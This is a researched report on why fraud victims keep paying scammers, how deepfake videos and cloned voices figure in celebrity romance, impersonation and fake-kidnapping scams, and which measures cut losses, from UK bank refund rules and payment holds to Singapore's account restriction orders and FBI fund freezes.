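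Secrecy keeps other people from interfering. DeLiema and colleagues report that scammers tell victims to hide the relationship and to lie to bank staff about what a payment is for. In a BBB survey, 16.4% of respondents said the scammer had asked them to switch to another means of communication. Switching moves the conversation away from platforms that might flag it, and perhaps from relatives who share an account.

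### Why victims keep paying

Small early rewards make a scam look genuine, and money already paid makes it hard to leave. Another BBB complainant took a job writing product reviews and had to complete 80 a day before being paid. Occasionally an order required the worker to pay, sometimes $60 and sometimes as much as $300, before they could finish the day's set and collect their earnings. A "mentor" urged them on. Eventually the scammers demanded $3,000 to complete a task. When the worker voiced suspicions in a group chat, nobody else seemed worried, as if they were all part of the scam. After five days, the worker had lost more than $1,800.

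The worker wasn't necessarily foolish to pay each small charge. Suppose a website shows a balance of $10,000 and demands a $500 fee to release it. The victim thinks there is some chance, p, that the site is genuine. Paying seems worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the fee:

p × balance > fee, or p > fee ÷ balance

In this example, p only has to be above 5%, so a victim who is 90% sure that the site is a fraud could still think the fee is worth the risk. Because the scammer sets both the fee and the balance, they can make almost any fee look small by comparison. Each new fee presents the same choice and can seem worth paying on its own, even if the fees add up to more than the balance.

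This calculation is simplified, and real victims may not think this way. But people don't have to believe a story fully to pay, and the calculation fits Modic and Anderson's survey, in which most people who responded to an advance-fee email hadn't found it plausible.

Some people pay scammers many times. The postal inspectors' first list contained 16,903 usable addresses, but only 2,857 remained after DeLiema and colleagues removed duplicates, an average of about six intercepted envelopes per address over 17 months. In the BBB's survey, 14.7% of respondents had lost money to scams at least three times.

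### Why some victims reject warnings

The same calculation may also explain why a good warning can fail. If a daughter reduces her father's confidence in a trading website from 80% to 20%, he may still pay the $500 fee. To stop him, she has to convince him that the money shown on the screen almost certainly doesn't exist.

Believing the warning also means accepting a loss straight away. Victims of an investment scam have to give up the hope that their savings are safe. In a romance scam, they also lose a partner, perhaps the only person who writes to them every day. Even people who have worked out the scam for themselves can find this hard. When the BBB surveyed victims of romance and friendship scams, about 71% said they had stopped contact immediately on realising what was happening, while the rest had not.

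Scammers often prepare their victims for warnings from other people. If the victim has already agreed to keep the relationship secret and lie to the bank, a worried relative or cashier looks like the interference the scammer predicted. The relative may also know far less about the "investment" than the victim, who has been discussing it for weeks.

Yu and colleagues suggest that older people may also hide a loss because they fear it will make others doubt their mental abilities and lead to a loss of independence. They may resist a son who tells them they've been scammed because they expect him to suggest taking over their bank account. The Japanese vulnerability scale includes an item on whether people worry that they will lose the trust of family and friends by talking to them about money.

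Real warnings can look like scams. The letters in the Chicago experiment warned people about a security breach, as scammers posing as banks do. DeLiema and colleagues put official logos on their survey and enclosed a $2 bill visible through the envelope window, but they suspect some people still ignored the survey because they took it for another scam. A person who has learned to distrust unexpected messages from the authorities may distrust a genuine one.

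More than a third of the people who replied said that they hadn't paid a scammer in the past year, although inspectors had intercepted payments from their homes. Some may have forgotten, or someone else in their home may have mailed the money. Others may have been ashamed or still believed that the prize was real.

These explanations are plausible, but the studies behind them didn't track how victims responded to an actual warning. Not all victims resist warnings. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial, found that letters to known victims reduced repeat losses.

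### Does "vulnerability" blame the victim?

Calling victims vulnerable can imply that they lost money because something is wrong with them. It can also draw attention away from the criminals and the companies that sell them advertising. This matters because victims of financial fraud often feel shame and blame themselves, according to *Financial Fraud Victimization Among Young Adults in Taiwan*, and people who expect blame are less likely to ask for help. The FBI says that shame and fear keep people from reporting sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of their victims.

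The stereotype of the gullible pensioner is unfair to the many older people who spot scams. One older man in Hong Kong, told that he had won a lucky draw, asked why the organisers needed his name and identity card number if he had already entered it. The stereotype may also make younger people think they are safe. Since 2014, the FTC has run a campaign called Pass It On to change how people talk about older adults and fraud. It treats older adults as people who can warn others.

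Vulnerability, as defined here, includes both lasting traits and passing circumstances, such as being short of $2,000 or lonely after a move. Such circumstances are not defects of character. Education and professional success do not protect people completely. The chief executive of a Kansas bank lost $47 million, and in the COVID-19 study, people with more education were more vulnerable, as were people who had already experienced fraud.

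Anyone can fall for a scam, but some people are at greater risk than others. All the factors that DeLiema and colleagues measured, including loneliness, money trouble and risky habits, explain 23% of the variation in how often known victims paid. In the Canadian study, cognition and personality together explain 18% of the variation in who became a victim. Most of the variation is unexplained and may come from circumstances nobody measured, the scam itself or luck, so even a person with none of the known risk factors can lose their savings.

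## When does the realism of the fake decide the outcome?

The realism of a fake matters most when the scammer poses as someone the victim knows personally and asks for money immediately. It matters less in a long romance scam, because the victim's trust comes mostly from months of messages. Documented cases fit this distinction fairly well, although we can't know whether the victims would still have paid if the fakes had been less realistic.

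### Ten months with Jon Bon Jovi

Leslie Pickett, a 55-year-old from Louisiana, had idolised the singer Jon Bon Jovi since she was 14. Someone using an unverified Instagram account with a photograph of Bon Jovi messaged her, and they later talked on WhatsApp and Telegram. PCWPlus' *Ez a nő 1 évig azt hitte, Jon Bon Jovival randizik*, a Hungarian account of the case, says the scammer sent her videos and flowers. Later he asked for money, supposedly for a meeting and a security check. By then he had spent seven months winning her trust, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake Jon Bon Jovi Used AI Videos to Scam Woman* (2026). She lost more than $10,000 and went so far into debt that her home faced foreclosure.

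The fakes varied in quality. The one reported video call lasted a few seconds and the picture was poor, yet Pickett said she seemed to be looking at the singer. The recorded videos were more impressive in one respect, because the man in them carried out her instructions within minutes, which a scammer with only old concert footage couldn't have managed.

Pickett became suspicious because the promised meetings kept falling through, not because of a flaw in a video. She asked the journalist Mariana van Zeller for help, and an ethical hacker then used a fake bitcoin transaction to trace the scammer to Lagos, Nigeria.

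Since a blurry call was good enough, a less lifelike face would probably have worked too, though one that ignored her instructions might not have. But she had also loved his music for four decades, and the first request came after seven months of messages and flowers.

Video quality probably mattered even less in one scam in Van Zeller's documentary. She posed as a target, and a supposed four-star general sent her videos on how to use a bitcoin ATM, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *National Geographic's new documentary 'Super Scam Me'* (2026).

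### Brad Pitt in a hospital bed

Anne, a 53-year-old French interior designer, lost €830,000 to a man posing as the actor Brad Pitt. The NZ Herald reports that the scam began in February 2023, when she opened an Instagram account to share photographs of a skiing holiday. The first message came from someone claiming to be the actor's mother, who said her son needed someone like Anne. "At first I said to myself that it was fake," Anne recalled in an interview quoted by Rolling Stone UK, adding that she wasn't used to social media.

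The scammer sent Anne a copy of Pitt's passport and asked her to pay customs charges on gifts. She transferred nearly €10,000. He then claimed to have kidney cancer and said his divorce had frozen his bank accounts. Anne, who had divorced her millionaire husband, sent the scammer her settlement.

SheThePeople's *French Woman Falls Victim To AI Scam Featuring Fake Brad Pitt* reports that the scammer avoided phone calls and kept to text. The best-known fakes he used are still pictures of Pitt in a hospital bed. Fortune (2025) reported that after Anne, the victim, told her story on the French channel TF1 in January 2025, social media users mocked the pictures and her for believing them, and TF1 took the programme off its websites. Those users already knew the pictures were fake, so they can't be sure how they would have judged them in her place. Still, pictures that strangers find ridiculous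 are far from the best that software can produce.

According to Mamamia, Anne praised the writing: "There are so few men who write you this kind of thing." Tyla (2025), an entertainment site, gives more weight to the pictures, which it says removed her doubts because the man in the bed was holding placards with her name on them. Both accounts may be right, since the messages could have made her want to believe and the placards could have given her a reason to. She began to see the truth only when she read about the real actor's girlfriend.

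The Daily Beast's *Woman Hands Over $850K to Scammer Posing as Brad Pitt* says that Anne has mental health problems, citing France 24. These would be evidence of vulnerability only if they began before the fraud, since losing €830,000 and facing public ridicule could have caused them.

### A scam without a face

Some victims pay without seeing any video. Jean Booth, a 43-year-old American, lost $90,000 over eight months to a boyfriend called Donnie, whom she had never met or even spoken to on the phone (Linderman, 2026, *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’*). Another edition of the story, *She knew he wasn’t real. She was in love with him anyway*, describes Booth waiting in a restaurant on the day Donnie is due to arrive, when part of her knows that he won't call.

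A more realistic fake could hardly have changed what Booth believed, because she already half knew the truth and kept hoping. There was no video for detection software to examine. Her case is the clearest support here for the view that vulnerability matters more than realism, at least for one person in one relationship.

### Doubters who wanted to see a face

Other victims had doubts until they saw a video. A scammer posing as the country singer Jelly Roll told Ronnie Flint, an Ohio man on disability benefits, that he had won $50,000 and a car. Flint only had to pay for shipping, which made this an advance-fee fraud. The scammer sent a photograph of the singer's driving licence, but Flint was still suspicious, according to Country Music Nation's *Ohio Man Loses Money To Scammer Using AI Videos*. He then received a video in which the singer appeared to say Flint's full name. "That got me,"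 he told reporters. He sent $70 in gift cards, which was all the money he had for the rest of the month, Taste of Country reports.

Paul Davis, an unemployed man from Southampton who has depression, also received a driving licence, apparently Jennifer Aniston's. He said the licence convinced him that she was real, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and he lost £200. He had also seen fake videos of her, so the licence wasn't the only influence on him. Davis might have paid without the videos, but Flint, whom a forged document had failed to convince, probably wouldn't have.

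In the fakes that persuaded Flint, Anne and Pickett, the celebrity appeared to respond to one particular fan by saying a name, holding up a name or following an instruction. Responding to a fan isn't quite the same as realism, because a video can do it without looking any more like genuine footage. It does depend on technology, because a scammer with stolen photographs can't easily make the celebrity address each fan. AI may therefore help scammers more by making fakes personal than by making them flawless.

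Live calls have a similar effect. AARP reports that a man claiming to be Keanu Reeves contacted Diane through an online word game while she was mourning her boyfriend. She was sceptical until he sent voice messages and appeared on a video chat. Over three years he took more than $160,000 from her. In AARP's *Don't Believe Your Eyes*, a Florida retiree called David is cautious about a woman he has met on Facebook until a video call reassures him. He lends her money and only later suspects she is an AI creation.

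Diane was grieving and David wanted company, so both had needs that a scammer could exploit. But they also had doubts, which a few minutes of video removed. Without the calls, they might have left. Vulnerability alone doesn't easily explain their losses, because they were just as lonely before the calls as after.

### A fake as an argument against a warning

Abigail Ruvalcaba's case is harder to classify because both explanations fit it. From October 2024, a scammer posing as the soap opera actor Steve Burton sent Ruvalcaba, a Southern California woman, videos in which he used her name and said he loved her. She paid at least $81,304, according to a police report cited in Bureau of AI's *Scammer used AI deepfakes of 'General Hospital' star Steve Burton*. She also sold her flat for $350,000, and her daughter Vivian stopped a further transfer of $70,000.

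Ruvalcaba learned at 27 that she had bipolar disorder, and her daughter says she was in a manic phase when the scammer found her. Hers is one of the few cases with a sign of vulnerability recorded long before the payment. The family is suing to reverse the sale of the flat, and the buyers' lawyer disputes that she was unfit to sign the contract. Her relatives therefore have a reason to emphasise the illness, but the diagnosis predates the scam.

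When Vivian told her the videos were fake, Ruvalcaba asked, "How are you telling me this is AI if it sounds like him?" and said she watched Burton on television all the time, Suggest reports. She later told a reporter that one of the videos still looked real to her, according to Atlanta Black Star (2025). She might well have believed a cruder fake, but it would have given Vivian flaws to point out. Vivian had little time to persuade her, since the sale went through in less than three weeks.

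### Better fakes, smaller losses

If realism decided how much people lose, the victims who saw the best fakes should have lost the most. The table lists cases roughly in order, from the most demanding fake to no fake at all. It adds a case from Fox 32 Chicago's *Loving A Lie*, in which a Chicago-area man had near-daily video calls with "Kay", a woman he met on Facebook Dating in 2024.

| Victim | Most demanding fake | Money lost | Source |
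|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago-area man | Video calls almost every day for months | $70,000 | Fox 32 Chicago |
| Diane | A video chat and voice messages | Over $160,000 | AARP |
| Leslie Pickett | Videos made to her instructions, and a call of a few seconds | Over $10,000 | IBTimes UK |
| Ronnie Flint | A video that included his full name | $70 | Taste of Country |
| Anne | Pictures with her name on placards | €830,000 | NZ Herald |
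| Jean Booth | No video or phone call | $90,000 | Linderman |

The losses don't follow that order. They depend far more on what each victim had to give, from a divorce settlement to the last $70 of the month. Realism could still affect whether someone pays, even if it doesn't affect how much. Software also may not have produced Kay's face. Some scam compounds hire women for video calls, and months of convincing daily calls would be much easier with a real person on camera.

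### Colleagues and friends

In 2024 an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent scammers about $25.6 million after a video meeting in Hong Kong. The other people in the meeting appeared to be executives, but all were deepfakes. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* describes the case as perhaps the first fraud to use several deepfakes in one meeting, though it wrongly calls the victim a bank manager.

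The scammers also relied on urgency and on the habit of following instructions from senior staff, but these would have achieved little without the faces. Without the video, the employee would have had only an unusual request to move a great deal of money. The employee had no months-long romance with a scammer, and nothing in the case suggests loneliness or debt, so a clumsy fake of colleagues would very likely have failed.

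The same paper describes two older thefts that used a fake voice and no video. In 2019 the head of a British subsidiary sent €220,000 to criminals who imitated his German boss's voice, including the accent. In 2020 a bank manager approved $35 million in transfers because he thought he recognised a company director's voice on the phone. Voice cloning was much cruder then than it is now. A fake only has to be excellent in the respect that the victim uses to recognise the person, and on a phone call the victim can't see the caller.

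CaraComp's *Deepfake video call* (2026) describes a private individual in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, who transferred 4.3 million yuan ($622,000) during a face-swapped video call. The caller posed as a friend who needed a deposit for a bidding process. People do lend money to friends, so the request made sense as long as the face was convincing, but it would have been absurd coming from a stranger.

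### Relatives in distress

96.3 ROV's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026) reports that a mother lost $5,400 to criminals who pretended to have kidnapped her daughter, using a clone of the daughter's voice. The voice may have persuaded the mother at first, but the hoax lasted five hours, long enough to phone her daughter many times. Something else, most likely fear of what the kidnappers would do, must have kept her from checking or made checking impossible.

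Experiments suggest that a cloned voice is usually good enough for that first moment. Barrington and colleagues, cited in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time and recognised a clone as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Identifying a speaker and detecting AI are separate judgements, and a scam depends mainly on the first, because a frightened parent is listening for whether the caller is their daughter rather than whether the voice is synthetic.

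The 80% figure may not apply to parents. A mother has heard her daughter's voice for years and might notice a flaw that a volunteer would miss. But she hears the voice screaming or crying, perhaps over a bad line, while a volunteer can listen calmly. It would also help to know how often the listeners matched two genuine recordings of the same speaker, because some may answer "same" out of habit.

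Older people disagree about whether they would be fooled. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on six discussion groups with 37 residents of an American retirement community, aged 70 to 94. Some doubted that cloned voices could be that convincing and couldn't believe they would fall for one. Others, especially those who had already lost money to scams, feared they would be fooled.

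One woman got a call from someone who said "grandma" and seemed hurt that she didn't know his name. She replied that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. A caller who relies on the victim to supply the name will fool some people, but others will ask who he is. If he had sounded like one particular grandson, she might never have asked. LaRubbio and colleagues similarly argue that code words and family questions help only if the person first finds the call suspicious.

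### Borrowed trust and new trust

These cases differ in where the trust came from. Pickett was already a fan of Bon Jovi, but the scammer posing as him still needed months to convince her that he cared about her. The victim in Inner Mongolia already trusted his real friend enough to lend him a large sum, so the scammer only had to look like that friend.

In the second kind of scam, the face or voice serves as proof of identity. If that proof fails, the victim has no other reason to trust the scammer. A romance scammer, by contrast, can blame the connection for an odd-looking video and go back to typing.

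Vulnerability explains less about who falls for a scam when almost everybody shares it. Nearly any parent would be terrified by a kidnapped child's voice, and accounts clerks are expected to follow a director's instructions. Calling them vulnerable doesn't distinguish those who pay from those who don't. The quality of the imitation and the person's chance to check vary more from one attempt to the next.

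The claim that vulnerability matters more than realism is weakest when people use a video call to check someone's identity. Careful people used to protect themselves by asking for a call, because an impostor couldn't easily fake one. David got his call and trusted "Bonnie" more because of it. The precaution now fails because the fakes improved, not because people became more gullible.

The argument has a limit in fake kidnapping calls, where the cloned voice causes fear, and fear temporarily makes a person more likely to pay. The realism of the voice creates this vulnerability, so the question of which mattered more may have no answer.

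### What the cases cannot show

Reporters choose unusual cases, such as that of a woman who lost €830,000 to a scammer posing as Brad Pitt, which made international news. A man who loses $2,000 to a scammer posing as a nurse doesn't get that coverage. Celebrity fakes and fakes good enough to impress a journalist are therefore more common in the news than in fraud as a whole.

Most failed attempts leave no record. If 1,000 parents hear a cloned voice and five pay, a newspaper may interview one of the five. Readers learn that the clone was convincing, but not that the other 995 hung up, called their child or noticed something wrong. The grandmother with three grandsons appears in a study only because researchers happened to ask.

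Victims interviewed afterwards may exaggerate how realistic a fake was, because it is less embarrassing to say that a video looked perfect than to admit ignoring several warnings. Relatives may understate its realism and emphasize an illness instead.

Old cases often come back as new ones. In September 2026, CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software, published an article with a headline about a police warning after a $622,000 theft. The warning came from police in northern India, but the theft took place in China and was already in the news in 2023. In February 2026, PYX 106's *Woman Lost Her Home And Life Savings* retold the Steve Burton case, which other outlets had covered the previous August, and identified the victim only as Abigail, so someone counting news stories could easily count her twice. Details also change, as when the headline of TechRadar's *‘She lost a lot of money.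 She almost lost her house’* turned Pickett's ten months into a year.

A fake that fooled someone in 2023 was made with much weaker software than scammers have today. Anne's hospital pictures were realistic enough to fool her then, but we can't infer from them how many more people a scammer could deceive with today's video.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by first measuring signs of vulnerability such as loneliness, then randomly assigning people to a good fake or a crude one. Researchers could give each participant a small sum that was theirs to keep, then record who sent it to the impostor. If 10% of lonely people sent the money after the good fake and 8% after the crude one, compared with 2% and 1% of everyone else, loneliness would matter far more than realism. If instead a good imitation of a friend persuaded 20% of both groups and a bad one 2%, realism would decide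 the outcome. The cases suggest that romance scams are closer to the first pattern and calls from a false friend or relative are closer to the second, so an experiment that tested only one kind of scam could be misleading about the other.

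## What stops people losing money?

Measures that target payments have some of the best measured results. In Britain, the amount people lost by being tricked into sending money to scammers fell by about a fifth after banks had to start refunding victims. Advertising checks, family code words and training can stop a scam earlier, but the money they save is harder to measure.

### Before the scammer makes contact

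A platform can refuse an investment advertisement because the advertiser has no licence, without judging whether the video is fake. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes an EU agreement that will require advertisers of financial services to show very large platforms and search engines that they may legally offer those services in the country concerned, or that they are acting for someone who may.

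Australia plans similar checks under its Scams Prevention Framework, a law that requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to fight scams. The Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) describes draft codes that would make platforms verify new advertisers and check advertisements before publishing them. Platforms would also have to re-verify advertisers whose identity or contact details changed, in case a scammer had taken over a genuine account.

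Licence checks could remove a lot of illegal advertising. Known offenders placed about two thirds of the illegal financial advertisements that regulators found in one week of April 2026. But the checks wouldn't stop a fake doctor selling a cream, who doesn't need a financial licence. They also take up honest advertisers' time, and the Treasury asked whether small businesses need extra protection from them. The Australian duties would not cover smaller platforms, because the draft applies only to those with at least 200,000 monthly Australian users and global revenue above $1 billion. The Federal Register of Legislation (2026) lists rules for 31 August that kept a user test and a revenue test.

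Platforms usually can't remove a scam advertisement until someone recognises it as a scam, and by then people have seen it. Platforms also earn money from the advertisements they fail to remove. The EU agreement tries to change that incentive. If a platform knows about fraudulent content and leaves it up, it will have to repay banks that have refunded the victims.

Singapore, whose government ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams, has some early figures on the effects of pressure on platforms. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), cases in which scammers reached victims through Facebook fell by 35.9% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. But cases fell by only 10.3% on Instagram, which Meta also owns, and by 16.2% on TikTok, while those on the marketplace Carousell rose by 17.1%. The orders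 may have helped on Facebook, but scams were declining on other social media too, and some scammers may have moved to other platforms.

Stricter codes followed in August 2026, but they can't explain the earlier fall. Platforms have until 31 January 2027 to comply, according to *Singapore Enhances Safeguards Against Online Scams, Compliance By End-Jan 2027* (Abu Hassan, 2026).

Labels on AI content are a weaker defence. One method attaches a record of origin to a file, but scammers have no reason to attach an honest one. Ashraf cites work by the US standards agency NIST showing that people distrust genuine content more when its record is incomplete or falsified than when it has no record. Ashraf also expects criminals to start forging these records. Experiments have found that a video can still influence people who have read a correct label on it.

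### When the target starts to believe

If a relative calls in distress, the safest response is to hang up and call them back on a number already saved in the phone. This works even against a perfect voice clone, because the real person answers. Calling a number the caller provides is useless, since the scammer can answer it.

Ashraf predicts that as calling back on a saved number becomes more common, scammers will intercept the return call and answer in a cloned voice. Nobody has tested that prediction. Scammers would have to take control of the phone line or divert the call, which is much harder than making a call in a cloned voice.

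The older Americans in LaRubbio and colleagues' discussion groups already relied on their families in this way. One said she would ask the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency, then phone that person herself. Others pointed out that this fails if nobody answers. Many had also agreed on a code word with relatives. A code word costs nothing, but it works best if the family agrees to ask for it before sending any money, however genuine the call seems.

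Grandchildren had given some participants simpler advice. One grandson told his grandparent not to answer unknown callers, because "if it's that important, they'll leave a message". This avoids the scammer, but participants said they had missed urgent medical calls by ignoring unknown numbers. LaRubbio and colleagues think the advice helped because it came before any scam. They suggest that schools teach teenagers to agree on code words with older relatives.

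The discussions show which habits people find practical, but did not measure how much money those habits save. The participants also had relatives to ask, whereas scammers prefer lonely targets, who may have nobody to call. Calling back is little help against an invented girlfriend or a fake Brad Pitt, because the victim has no trusted number for either.

When one of Singapore's large retail banks phones a customer, its app shows a notification at the start of the call, so a customer who sees no notification has reason to hang up. The police plan to try something similar by calling the public from numbers that share a recognisable prefix. These measures protect only against people posing as the bank or the police.

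People can practise these habits in training. From March to August 2026, Singapore ran an exercise in which automated callers imitated scammers, using scripts similar to those in real government impersonation scams. About 5,000 people took part, but that number doesn't show whether they became harder to deceive, or for how long. To find out, the police could make surprise test calls to some participants after one month and to others after six, and compare them with people who had signed up but not yet been trained. They would also need to vary the script, since people might learn to recognise one story without becoming better at rejecting others.

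The evidence is stronger for warnings sent to people who have already paid a scammer. A randomised trial in the United States found that letters to known victims of mail fraud reduced repeat losses. Those victims had a recent reason to pay attention, so the same letter might help the general public less.

### When the money leaves the account

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and firms can deduct up to £100 or refuse a customer who was too careless.

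Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, compares the first year of these rules with 2023. Monthly losses were about 21% lower under the rules, equivalent to £73 million a year. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluation includes only scams that victims reported within six months. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million transferred, so a drop in the number of payments can't explain the decrease.

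All firms came under the rules at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The evaluation instead looks at which firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money as a share of their total payments cut that share by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest shares cut theirs by no more than 23%, and some made no cut. This pattern fits the idea that the rules caused the fall, because the worst firms had the most to gain from stopping fraud. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have more ordinary figures in the next, which could account for some of the difference.

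The share of losses refunded to customers also rose, from 54% to 65%. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) gives a higher figure of 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026. That figure covers only losses that qualify under the rules, while the 65% also covers many that don't, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, although differences in record-keeping explain some of that gap.

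Critics of refunds worry that people will take less care if someone else bears the loss. The PSR sees no sign of this so far, and firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. The low rejection rate is weak evidence, because firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care is hard to enforce. Low awareness of the rules is a better reason to doubt that refunds have made people careless. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rules existed. People could become less careful as more of them hear about the rules.

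Some scammers have probably moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rules caused that whole increase, the net saving would be £34 million a year, less than the £44 million to £56 million that firms spend each year on extra prevention and administration. The calculation is rough, because the international figures are based on the date victims reported the scam. Fraud might also have grown without the rules, in which case the rules saved more than £73 million.

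The evaluation can't yet show what happened to long investment scams. In 594 cases taken on by Refundee, a firm that represents victims, people took up to 18 months on average to report an investment scam. British rules require them to tell their bank within 13 months of the payment, so many could miss the deadline while they still believe their profits are real.

### What a bank can notice

British firms have added customer warnings, payment holds, specialist fraud teams and closer monitoring of incoming money. The 21% fall reflects all of these measures together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

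Holding a payment gives the victim's fear or excitement time to fade and gives the bank time to ask questions. A hold can fail if the scammer has told the victim what to say. The receiving bank doesn't depend on the victim's answers, because it can see when a new account suddenly takes in large sums from strangers and passes them on within minutes.

Like deepfake detectors, payment holds produce many false alarms because fraud is rare. Suppose a system stopped 90% of scam money and wrongly stopped 1% of everything else. At £116 of fraud per £1 million of payments, it would hold about £104 of scam money and £10,000 of honest payments, so only about 1% of the money it held would be on its way to a scammer. These error rates are invented, but they show why banks can't delay every payment that looks slightly odd. Banks can still tolerate many more false alarms than a platform that labels genuine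 videos as fake, because a mistaken hold may only mean a phone call for an honest customer. Frontier Economics found that the extra delays in Britain fell mainly on riskier payments and customers.

EU banks will have to check that the recipient's name matches the account details and refuse the payment if it doesn't. This could stop someone who thinks they are paying a friend but has a stranger's account number. It won't help when the scammer says the money must go to a "lawyer" and gives the real name on the account.

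The EU rules also require a full refund when a scammer has posed as an employee of the customer's bank, provided the customer tells both the police and the bank. To get a refund, someone who invests because of a fake Elon Musk would probably have to show that the bank lacked proper fraud controls. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted the rules on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Mondaq reports that they will apply 21 months after they enter into force, which means the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

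In Australia, most of the new duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from ASIC, the financial regulator that will supervise the banks. Companies that break them face penalties of up to $50 million per breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). The government has proposed automatic refunds for verified losses under $3,000. The country's financial complaints authority will hear disputes from March 2027 (Martin, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*, 2026).

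Australian banks already face some pressure. *Australian regulator calls $24.6 million HSBC Australia fine a world first* (Prickett, 2026) describes a penalty over how the bank protected its customers from fraud. It is too early to say whether the wider framework reduces losses.

### Blocking a victim's own account

Singapore's police can stop people from paying scammers even when the victims insist. Under a law in force since July 2025, the police can order banks to block a person's transfers, withdrawals and credit. To do so, the police must reasonably believe that the person is about to send money to a scammer, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025).

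An order restricting a likely scam victim's bank accounts lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, according to MustShareNews' *Police can now restrict bank accounts of likely scam victims* (2025). It is meant as a last resort, after relatives, social workers or counsellors have tried to help. Fintech News Singapore reports that officers consider whether the person is still talking to the scammer, has already sent money and still believes the story.

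The police had issued 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. The police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer. The other two had reached the limit on extensions, so their protection ended whether or not the people involved had stopped believing the scammer.

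Losses to scams in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, to S$410.6 million. Twelve orders can't account for much of that fall, because they are for a small group of people whom nobody has managed to persuade. The wider problem they address is common, as victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in those six months.

The main objection is that adults are entitled to make bad decisions with their own money. They may gamble, lend to unreliable friends or support a partner their children dislike. Singapore's law lets the police override that freedom without the person's consent, as the regulatory news service Vixio points out. The police could also be wrong about the partner. An order stays in force during an appeal, and the Commissioner of Police makes the final decision, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection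 from Scams Act 2025*.

Daily life also becomes harder. Ten of the 12 people had to ask the police for money for daily expenses, and the police approved those requests. Banks said allowing limited spending without individual approval would require major changes to their systems, and the government has decided not to prioritize this.

Supporters can reply that a deceived person isn't choosing what they think they are choosing. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* (1859) that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, another person may pull them back, because the person crossing doesn't want to fall into the river. Likewise, someone who sends money for Brad Pitt's cancer treatment doesn't want to give it to a stranger, so blocking the transfer stops a payment that could never have done what they wanted.

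The comparison is less helpful once the person has been warned. Mill thought people who know about a danger should usually be free to take the risk, and Singapore's orders are mostly for people who have already been told they are dealing with a scammer. One answer is that they haven't accepted the risk, because they don't believe the warning. This seems right for a victim who is certain the trading account is real, but less convincing for someone like Jean Booth, who half knew her online boyfriend didn't exist and may have valued the hope more than the money.

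The reply therefore justifies a short hold better than a long one. A hold of a few days gives the person time to check and still leaves the decision to them. Restrictions that continue for months after the person has heard all the evidence come much closer to replacing their judgement with that of the police.

### Getting the money back

When someone reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. If the money has already moved to a second account, the FBI tries to freeze it there. For transfers abroad, it works with the US Treasury's financial crime unit and foreign police. In 2025 the FBI used this process in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%.

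Most victims have a much smaller chance of recovering their money. The $679 million was about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. The process has mainly served companies that paid a false invoice or followed a forged instruction, and they often discover the mistake quickly. It covered only 64 cases of investment fraud among victims aged 60 and over, fewer than one for every 200 investment complaints they filed.

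Reporting a theft quickly matters because scammers try to move the money first. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 after receiving an email that appeared to come from their lawyers. The full amount was still in the receiving account when the FBI asked the bank to freeze it. If the scammers had already converted it to cryptocurrency and moved it to their own wallet, the bank would have had nothing to freeze. The FBI advises victims to contact their bank immediately, ask it to recall the transfer and then file a complaint with the full transaction details.

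Singapore's police say they "recovered" S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, but they explain that this is money they froze, not money they returned to victims.

Victims of investment scams rarely report quickly because they think their money is growing. The FBI's Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, looks for these victims and warns them. In 2025 it notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved them about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each. The operation stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings and one woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. It also referred 38 victims to a specialist for suicide intervention.

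The savings are an estimate of what people would have lost without the call, but some would have stopped sending money anyway because they ran out or became suspicious. Comparing people the FBI reached early with similar people it reached later would give a more reliable estimate. Still, the individual cases show that a warning can stop someone who is about to send a large sum. The operation's estimated savings equal only about 3% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025.

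Singapore's police also contact people while they are being scammed. They and their partners say this prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026, equal to almost a third of what victims reported losing.

### Scams that offer to recover the money

Scammers who have taken a victim's money can return posing as a lawyer, an investigator or an official and offer to recover it for a fee. They sound genuine because they already know the victim's name, phone number and losses.

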